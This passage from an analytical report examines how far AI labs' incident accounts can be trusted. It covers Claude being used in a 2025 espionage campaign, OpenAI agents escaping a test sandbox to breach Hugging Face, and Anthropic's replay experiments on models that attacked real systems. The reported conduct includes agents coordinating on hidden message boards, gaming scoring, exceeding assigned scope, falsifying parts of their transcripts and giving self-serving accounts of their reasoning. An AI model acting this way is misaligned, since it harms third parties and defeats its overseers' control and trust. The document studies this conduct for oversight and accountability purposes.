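Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things" that existing products could detect. Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The objection therefore concerns novelty and does not affect whether the campaign took place. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to respond.

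Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent is harder to defend. The company based it on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and "activity patterns", but published no count. It also changed what the figure was a percentage of. According to the full report, Claude did that share of the "tactical work", and according to the short post, of "the campaign". In his spoken testimony, Graham applied the figure to work that had previously required humans, and in his written testimony, to the campaign's tasks.

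The human share of the work could differ a great deal depending on how it is measured. In one worked example in Anthropic's report, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spends five to twenty minutes. People did roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the work by time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20 per cent Anthropic assigned them overall, but their share would be much larger if measured by the decisions that determined whether an attack went ahead. Anthropic's estimate also appears to leave out building the framework, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part of the system.

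Anthropic treated the speed of the operation as proof that the model was acting autonomously. In its short post, it originally claimed "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which lowers the rate by a factor of hundreds. A person could not type even that fast, but a simple script could send requests at that rate. The speed shows that software was running the exchange, but not how much Claude decided for itself.

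Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the models gave these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when other users got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. He misread the figure, which was Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. GTG-1002 seems to have had the same trouble as other users, and Murray suggests that Claude's false claims may help explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

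There was also outside evidence that such an attack was feasible. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent beat nine out of ten participants in a test on a live network, and 82 per cent of the weaknesses it reported were valid.

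Tentler's doubt about what the models could do has therefore not held up well. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that he also wanted to see logs, which is a stronger point. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for similar evidence, including prompts, code samples and failures. Without it, she wrote, defenders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which they could attribute to standard tools. These requests concern the models' autonomy, and Anthropic has not answered them publicly in any detail.

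### Motive and attribution

heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Anthropic's report does end rather like an advertisement, advising security teams to try AI for defence and mentioning that the company's own investigators used Claude extensively. Anthropic also had a political interest, because it wants the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Graham argued for this in the same testimony that described the Chinese attack, and members of Congress then used the attack to criticise sales of Nvidia chips to China.

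But a company writing an advertisement would be unlikely to mention that a cover story had fooled Claude, that Claude had made up results, or that the group had been attacking for up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed. Card's charge is a reason to distrust the emphasis on "first" and "autonomous", but it is not evidence that the campaign was invented.

The attribution to China deserves more scrutiny than it got, because the report gives no grounds for it. Klein and Graham later cited technical evidence from the network that hid the attackers' location, similarities to earlier Chinese operations, and targets that suited Chinese intelligence. They also said the operators kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. That schedule suggests that the operators had jobs in China, but it does not identify their employer. The technical evidence may be much stronger, but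 outsiders cannot examine it, and Klein said there was more that he could not disclose.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own, and suggested that the group wanted publicity. That is hard to reconcile with the group's efforts to hide. Graham's simpler explanation is that the attackers probably chose Claude because it was good at the work. In September 2026, Anthropic referred to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is more cautious than the "high confidence" it had expressed in 2025. This may be only a difference in wording, since the later report also describes other groups as suspected.

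### Repetition and corroboration

Others soon repeated the story with details that Anthropic had not claimed. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. At the December hearing, a congressman described an attack on American organisations, and Coates spoke of targets across the United States, but Graham described the targets in written testimony as foreign governments and global companies. Lee then referred to "approximately 30 US targets" in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Some of the global companies may be American, but Anthropic has not published a list of the targets.

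The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the facts better than Anthropic's own headline. But the committee and the news coverage both relied on Anthropic's findings, so the company's report, the coverage and the hearing should count as a single source.

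Evidence for the general pattern has grown since. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws partly on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, describes attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic claims that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of actor the company investigated. These reports make the 2025 account more plausible but don't confirm it. No victim or government seems to have vouched for the campaign from its own records yet.

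The campaign very probably took place. Anthropic told authorities and affected organisations about it and gave indicators to rival labs, so many people could have exposed an invented attack. Graham also repeated the account under oath. The same reasoning does not support the percentage, because nobody outside Anthropic had the logs needed to contradict it. The percentage is best read as a rough impression that Claude did most of the routine work.

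Anthropic has since partly conceded Beaumont's point by including indicators in its September 2026 report. One case in the report also has outside support. Anthropic describes how Russian operators tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, and Microsoft had reported on the method two months earlier.

### When detail does harm

Details that let defenders check a report can also help attackers. Coates told Congress, citing Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix weaknesses in network edge devices, the equipment that connects them to the internet. Attackers could begin mass exploitation of weaknesses on CISA's list in a median of five days. A report that described an unrepaired weakness too precisely could therefore give attackers several weeks to exploit it before it was fixed. An exact account of how someone deceived a model would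 help others do the same.

Publishing indicators can also warn the attackers. The same Russian operators, who were already using Claude to rebuild detected software, would learn from a published file fingerprint which file to change next. A victim may be identifiable from a sector, a country and a date even if the report leaves out its name. Some of the lab's evidence may also have come from a partner who insisted on secrecy, or from a detection method that would stop working if attackers knew about it.

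These reasons justify withholding some things, but not everything Anthropic withheld. It could have published the number of tasks, the number of human approvals and the method behind its 80 to 90 per cent figure without naming a victim or teaching anyone to hack. Publishing addresses the attackers had already abandoned would also have carried little risk. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, critics could wait for the full model and test it, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's percentage unless the company publishes the count or lets someone else see the logs.

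### Delay, confidential sharing and outside review

People who find a software flaw commonly tell its maker privately and allow a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, before they publish. A lab could do something similar by issuing a short warning at once and releasing indicators some months later. Attackers replace their addresses and files, so old indicators do little to block new attacks, but a victim can still look for them in saved logs. The delay has to be fairly short because many organisations delete their logs.

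Delaying publication works less well for details other than software weaknesses. Describing a weakness does much less harm once the maker has repaired it, but no repair makes it safe to name a victim or a secret source. A trick that deceived one model may also work on the next. Delay also means the public has to trust the lab until the evidence appears, which is often when the report has the most influence. Congress held its hearing on GTG-1002 just 34 days after Anthropic's announcement, so under a 90-day rule the members would still have had no indicators.

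Anthropic chose confidential sharing instead. This gets help to defenders quickly and lets them compare the indicators with their own records. Anthropic was not unusual in having one version for the public and another for partners, since security companies do something similar. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) is a public summary, and the company keeps the indicators and technical details in a separate series on its own platform.

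The disadvantage is that the public never learns what the recipients found. They may have confirmed the attack, found no trace of it, or not looked. Even Congress had trouble establishing what the government knew. One congressman wanted to thank the part of the Department of Homeland Security that had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not name it and offered to follow up. Another asked what the department and CISA could see when someone misuses an AI tool, and Graham was not familiar with the details. These gaps are not suspicious, because he does not run the threat intelligence team, but they left the committee unable to say publicly whether any agency had checked Anthropic's account.

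A lab can also let a trusted outsider read the logs in confidence and publish a verdict. This is the best way to settle how autonomous Claude was, because a reviewer could count the human decisions without revealing the attackers' methods. Anthropic has now signed the agreement it had been discussing with METR, which covers the break-ins that Anthropic's own models committed during tests. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information. Nothing similar seems to have happened for GTG-1002.

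A reviewer of that campaign would also need to contact victims, because some of the successes claimed in Claude's logs never happened. The review would give readers a second opinion, but they could not repeat the count or check that the lab had handed over every log, and they would have to trust the reviewer's competence and independence.

A lab can combine these arrangements. In November 2025, Anthropic could have published its counts and method, released the indicators to defenders immediately and to the public a few months later, and asked a reviewer to confirm the intrusions with the victims. Readers would then have had much better evidence for judging both the intrusions and Claude's part in them. They would probably still have had to take the link to the Chinese state on trust, because the strongest evidence for it may be the hardest to publish safely.

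## Was the Hugging Face breach a publicity stunt?

OpenAI is very unlikely to have staged its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to advertise its models, although some people concluded that it had. Unlike the 2025 espionage campaign, the break-in became public through its victim. Hugging Face disclosed it five days before OpenAI did, without knowing who the attacker was. The complaint that OpenAI presented its own carelessness as a feat of its models is much better supported.

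### The breach and the announcements, in order

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a collection of exercises (869, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport). In a typical exercise, the model gets a piece of software, usually with a hint about a weakness, and has to break in. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work, because it wanted to see everything they could do. The models ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that keeps local copies of public software packages.

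The trouble had begun on 12 May when, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent in a training run could not open a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added more, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages and probing the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It took that copy of the program offline, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

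Agents built a new message board the next day. The best account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat the scoring. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on.

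Agents got back onto the internet through another unknown flaw in Artifactory. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's public service. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's report, they ran their own commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack.

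Hugging Face's own staff and software caught the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" and said the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still could not name a lab.

OpenAI didn't know at first that it had caused the breach either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk the company gave in August. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. On 19 July, it noticed the attack on its own Artifactory and began to investigate. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised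 that the breach came from its own test.

OpenAI went public about the breach on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a forensic timeline on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of them on a single day. The technical report and the METR and Redwood study both appeared on 26 August.

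### The case for a stunt

Hedvig Kjellström, a professor of robotics in Stockholm, told a Swedish newspaper that the Hugging Face breach might have been a publicity stunt, according to Häggström's *Going rogue*. Alderson writes in *The first known runaway AI agent* that most of the comments he read treated it as marketing.

Someone who believes the breach was a stunt could argue that both companies had something to gain. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to catch up with its rival Anthropic, whose Mythos model had won it a reputation for hacking ability. On this view, a break-in by an unreleased model would impress investors more than a benchmark score. Hugging Face promotes open models, which anyone can download and run, and it was able to report that one of them had helped it analyse the attack. Within days its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was asking OpenAI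 for $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The announcement also read like a product launch. OpenAI (2026) titled it *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, quoted Delangue's thanks for the collaboration, and mentioned that Hugging Face had joined its programme for trusted security users. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, who wrote, "Both companies look great." The disclosed harm was also conveniently small. Hugging Face lost no public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers. The two companies held nearly all the evidence.

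These facts are a fair reason to ask whether the breach was a publicity stunt. But most of them concern what the companies did after the break-in, and a company that has had a real accident will also hire good writers and try to look good. Showing that the breach was a stunt requires evidence about how it started.

The theory also has two versions, which need different evidence. One is that Hugging Face took part willingly, and the other is that OpenAI deliberately had its agents attack the company without its knowledge.

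### Why the theory fails

The order of events, which Alderson points out, is the simplest reason to doubt that Hugging Face was a partner. A company that had agreed to help advertise OpenAI's models would presumably mention OpenAI, but Hugging Face wrote instead that the attacker might have used a freely available model. It also complained about the kind of model OpenAI sells, which would be an odd way to promote the company. It said that commercial American models had refused to help with its investigation because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, and that it had turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model.

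Hugging Face's report to law enforcement also counts against a joint stunt, because telling the police about an invented crime is itself a crime, and both companies would have risked prosecution. Delangue later said he believed there was no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether his company would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

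Some of the evidence comes from other companies. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes for a new version of Artifactory credit OpenAI's staff with reporting eight security flaws, and that the outside service the agents used as a base belonged to a firm called Modal. These details confirm that the flaws and the route were real, but they don't show who decided to use them.

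Hugging Face's evidence also predates OpenAI's involvement in the case. On 16 July, before either company knew that OpenAI was responsible, Hugging Face reported that it had more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI later contributed to the forensic timeline, which could lead a suspicious reader to discount it, but the later total of events is only slightly higher than the figure Hugging Face had already reported.

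Most of this evidence is consistent with OpenAI having acted alone, since Hugging Face would then be an honest victim with honest logs. The evidence against that version comes from inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning traces, and a copy of the main message board. They could trace how agents found the board, gave up on the intended solutions, and moved towards Hugging Face, and they reported no instruction from a person to attack it. However, the transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read them, OpenAI chose the terms of access, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Even so, a hidden order to attack would have had to leave no trace in a very large body of material.

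People at OpenAI have also talked to the press. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report in which three sources described notes where an agent explained how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Newport relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. These sources were willing to embarrass their company, but none of them seems to have said the attack was faked, which would have been a far bigger story.

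OpenAI also complicated its first announcement on 28 July, when it added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends such dated corrections because they preserve a record of what a company knew and when. In August OpenAI described the alarms its staff had not acted on, which a company that wanted to look powerful could have left out.

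### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It requires a starting probability, called the prior, and estimates of how likely each piece of evidence would be if the theory were true and if it were false. All the figures below are illustrative, because nobody has counted how often AI companies stage break-ins.

A suspicious reader might start by giving the stunt theory a 30 per cent chance. The victim disclosed the breach early and named no lab. The reader might expect this in 5 per cent of staged cases, because the planners would want the product named, and in 50 per cent of real ones, because some victims stay silent or already know who attacked them. Outsiders also read the transcripts and found them consistent with a real incident. The reader might give this a 20 per cent chance in a staged case, where someone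 would have to forge the transcripts or keep the outsiders away, and a 90 per cent chance in a real one.

Now imagine 1,000 such affairs. By the reader's prior, 300 are staged and 700 are real. The early, unnamed disclosure occurs in 15 of the staged cases and 350 of the real ones. Of those, the transcripts pass inspection in 3 staged cases and 315 real ones. So among the 318 affairs that look like this one, 3 are staged:

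0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.003 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 0.009

The reader who began at 30 per cent should end at about 1 per cent. The first clue alone would have lowered the figure to about 4 per cent.

Multiplying the figures assumes that, once we suppose the affair was staged or suppose it was real, learning one clue doesn't change the chance of the other. A critic can reasonably deny this. Conspirators careful enough to have the victim publish first and leave out the name would probably also prepare convincing transcripts, so the chance of the second clue in the staged case would be much higher than 20 per cent.

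The critic can also change the prior, or switch to the version in which OpenAI deceived Hugging Face. In that version, Hugging Face's behaviour is no evidence either way, because it would act as it would after a real accident. The transcripts would also be much weaker evidence, because they would be genuine records of a genuine attack and OpenAI would only have to hide the order that started it.

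| What the critic changes | Chance that OpenAI staged the breach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% |
| The prior is 70% | 4.9% |
| Careful planners would produce convincing transcripts 80% of the time | 3.7% |
| Hugging Face was deceived, so its disclosure is equally likely either way | 8.7% |
| Hugging Face was deceived, and the transcripts would pass 80% of the time | 27.6% |
| The same, but with a prior of 2% | 1.8% |

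If Hugging Face was deceived and the transcripts were mostly genuine, the probability of a stunt is 27.6 per cent, almost the 30 per cent the reader started with. These two clues are therefore very weak evidence against a plot by OpenAI alone, and a reader who rejects that plot has to rely mainly on a low prior. There is a good case for one, and even 2 per cent seems too high. OpenAI would have had to order a crime against a company whose logs it did not control, trust everyone involved to keep quiet, and risk prosecution, all for publicity it could have got more safely from a benchmark result.

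The 1 per cent estimate is therefore only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. The calculation does show what evidence would help someone who believes the breach was a stunt. More talk about OpenAI's motives would raise the prior a little, while proof that a manager ordered the attack on Hugging Face would settle the question.

### What the serious critics dispute

The best-informed critics accept that the break-in happened and that OpenAI's models carried it out. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) says she is not accusing OpenAI of orchestrating the breach. She quotes a remark that the attack was "not a marketing pitch you morons", which she credits to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The German commentary *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it was no PR stunt") (Weiß, 2026) quotes nearly the same words from a post by Robert Miles,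 who makes videos about AI safety.

The main disagreements are about how far the models acted on their own, how much OpenAI is to blame, and whether it presented the incident honestly.

Klonick mainly objects to how OpenAI described the breach. She argues that it portrayed models so capable and persistent that they forced their way out, when it should have described a company that turned off its safeguards and built a poor sandbox. She connects this with "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps advertise them. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, was blunter in *Straight Arrow*, calling the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

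OpenAI's text supports much of this. The company described the incident as "unprecedented", praised its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and ended by encouraging other defenders to apply for access to them. It listed new protections but did not apologise, although Hugging Face, the victim, apologised to its users for the disruption. Security specialists also found the technique less impressive than OpenAI's language suggests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* found that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not.

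The July announcement's omissions are more damaging than its tone. OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", but did not mention that agents had taken control of Artifactory in that environment only weeks before. It also wrote, truthfully, that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but that discovery came six days after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had published. A reader of the announcement would probably have assumed that OpenAI discovered it much sooner.

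OpenAI labelled its findings preliminary, and its August report explains that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. But staff had known about the takeover of Artifactory since 5 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that other AI executives were publicly demanding more information by 24 July. The full sequence of events took another month to come out.

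### Was it negligence?

Newport goes further than Klonick and argues that nothing surprising happened. He writes that ExploitGym agents exist to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that language models are known for producing odd plans. He was struck instead by OpenAI's "sloppiness" in letting such plans run without supervision. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, whom Klonick quotes, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

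Klonick and Newport both wrote in July, when they had little evidence beyond the companies' statements and press reports. The August report strengthened their charge considerably. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised it as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The restart on 7 July is especially hard to defend. OpenAI had learned two days earlier that agents could take over Artifactory, blocked the routes they had used, and then relied on the same program to contain more agents. Those agents had got through it by the night of 9 July at the latest. OpenAI's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" understates its failure.

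Outside experts pointed to other missing protections. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, suggested that OpenAI should have cut the test machines off from outside networks altogether. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that the company had only just added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. Alderson points out that programs like Artifactory exist to control which packages a company's own engineers install, so it was a mistake to trust one to contain a skilled attacker.

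Klonick's summary, that "someone left the door open", is too simple, because the agents had to find flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. Saxe also called the test "totally normal", something labs had done for years. If he is right, OpenAI followed standard industry practice after its models had become too capable for it. That may still be negligence, particularly after the alarms in June.

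### The argument over "rogue"

OpenAI's July announcement never used the word "rogue". The word came from headlines and then became central to a dispute in which people often used it differently. It could mean that a model adopts a goal of its own, that it does something its developers never allowed, or only that no person was directing it.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" in *Scientific American*. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that the agent had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that the model was "definitely rogue" in the sense that it did something clearly unintended, though he agreed that it had developed no malicious goal. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people had decided to switch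 off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University saw the highest level of autonomy yet in a language model's hacking. These last two views can both be right, because people removed the safeguards and no person chose Hugging Face as a target, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* presents them as opposed.

The August evidence helps with two of the three meanings, direction by people and permission. Wijk and colleagues describe hundreds of agents that divided up work and assigned tasks to one another over several days without human instruction. They also report that agents joined the attack although they recognised in their reasoning traces that it was outside their assigned tasks. This counts heavily against Woodward's first sentence and Newport's claim that the agents did what ExploitGym agents are for. An ExploitGym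 exercise gives the model a particular target to break into. OpenAI wanted to measure that skill, but Hugging Face was not part of the test.

There is much less support for the idea that the agents had a new goal. They appear to have been trying to pass their tests. The companies first believed the agents were doing this by finding the answers, but METR and Redwood later concluded that they were doing it by learning how the scoring worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

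Häggström denies that this should comfort anyone. He was answering Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, who had warned against attributing motives to the models that the evidence did not support. Häggström accepts Buckley's facts but replies with a well-known thought experiment, in which a machine ordered to make as many paperclips as possible destroys everything of value because it never stops following that order. The machine has no goal of its own either. He argues that if "didn't go rogue" accurately describes that catastrophe, the phrase cannot also mean that there is nothing to worry about.

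The argument is sound as a point about language. A model can be dangerous while pursuing exactly the goal it was given, so a lack of malice is little evidence of safety. But the argument doesn't establish how close the Hugging Face breach came to catastrophe, which depends on what the models could do and how easily people could have stopped them.

### Newton's charge of denialism

The journalist Casey Newton, who writes *Platformer*, thought the sceptics were refusing to accept the facts. He discloses at the top of his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but his argument rests on public facts that readers can check.

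Some people on Bluesky, a social network, told Newton that the attack was a marketing stunt. He replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and that law enforcement had become involved. Others said that models have no intentions, or that they were only acting out science fiction from their training data. Newton thought neither claim would matter much to a company whose servers an AI was breaking into. He thought such arguments encouraged people to stop thinking about the subject.

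He is right about the stunt theory. He also points out, as the negligence critics sometimes don't, that a lab can be fully responsible for what its models do and still not fully control them. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledges both kinds of fault. It describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, and it accompanied a report that describes many security failures.

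Newton is less convincing on Klonick's stronger criticism, that OpenAI chose the most flattering description of the breach after it happened. He grants that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that any benefit would outweigh the risk of a model nobody can control. This is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI wanted the breach, but it doesn't address Klonick's criticism, because a company can lose a great deal from an accident and still describe it in the most flattering way.

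How the breach is described may also influence the law. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large AI companies report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down. Klonick fears that lawmakers who picture an unstoppable machine will focus on an off switch. She thinks this breach calls instead for outside audits of testing, duties to report, and liability for harm to others. The events of June support her on the off switch, because OpenAI's staff could have stopped that test run but reviewed it and let it continue.

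## Can a lab be believed about why its model misbehaved?

Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins within six weeks of publishing it. The company's July 2026 account was right about nearly everything the models did, but wrong about why they did it, because it relied on what the models wrote about their own reasons. By September, Anthropic had tested whether those reasons affected the models' behaviour and found that they had very little effect in the incident that worried it most.

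### The explanation of July

The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic argued in July that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real companies for part of the simulation, because the prompts wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. On this account, the main remedy was to isolate the test better, although the company conceded that Claude Mythos 5 had gone too far and needed more training.

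There was some evidence that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. Before uploading its malicious software to PyPI, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections and the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic also thought, cautiously, that more advanced models might behave better, since its newest one, an unreleased research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

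A model may write "this is a simulation" in its trace for at least two reasons. It may have made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the situation was real. Or it may have been set on finishing the task and produced whatever reasoning allowed it to continue. Both would leave the same words in the log, so reading the log cannot distinguish them. An experimenter has to change what the model sees and check whether its actions change too.

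### What the experiments found

By the end of August, Anthropic was running a deeper analysis, which it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It published the results on 9 September. Researchers still relied mainly on reading what the models had done and written, but they now checked their reading in other ways. One was resampling, in which they cut a log at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times.

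The first test was whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all. Fresh copies of the model saw each piece of output from the incident by itself, without the rest of the log, and judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised the output as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. In 72 per cent it described the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't raise the question. The model could evidently recognise real systems from their output, but it interpreted the same output differently in the middle of the task.

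Next, the researchers made the signs stronger. The results for three models appear below.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the PyPI attack | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often (roughly 45%) |
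| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% |
| Research model | Nothing; they replayed the moment when it had stopped | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | Offered a command to end an impossible task without penalty | It gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target |
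| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It touched the target in 67% instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | It touched the target in 23%, nearly always only to read |

The Mythos 5 results are very hard to explain as an honest mistake. If a false belief had caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks, but it changed only what the model wrote, not what it did. Still, the flat statement did stop the original plan, so the model was not simply indifferent to harming real people. Anthropic settled on two faults that fit both results. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could do harm.

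Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run when the researchers paused the log at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it had committed to the PyPI plan, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, hardly any did. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers, rather than 13, when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest, but some of its answers contradicted each other, so they cannot all have been accurate reports of what it "believed".

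Part of the cause may be the model's own recent activity rather than a motive. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays, but in only 40 per cent when the same reminder came three turns earlier. A few turns of activity were enough to weaken an explicit instruction. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also biased how the model interpreted new evidence, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

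Replays undermined the most reassuring part of the July report, the research model's decision to stop. That decision was real, but the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays and carried on attacking in most of them. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still stop eventually if each decision is fairly independent of the last, but it doesn't know whether that was true here.

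Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It wrote that the company was real but attacked it anyway, assuming that anything it could reach with the right name must be part of the exercise. It answered yes in 75 per cent of samples when asked whether it had authorisation, but said every time that nobody had granted it when asked who had. July's explanation, a false belief that the world was simulated, never fitted this model well, and the July report had recorded that Opus 4.7 recognised its target as real.

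Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, when it was collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, and noticed a batch that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so did not work. After seven more attempts to give up, and some searching, it got into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. "Operational failure" describes this case better than the others, though the model also never questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and reported nothing else as severe.

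### How far to trust the revised account

Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". That admission is credible because it reflects badly on the company, and the same report contains a more damaging one. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the available tests showed only slightly worse conduct, so the company chose it. Anthropic now calls dropping the impossible tasks a mistake.

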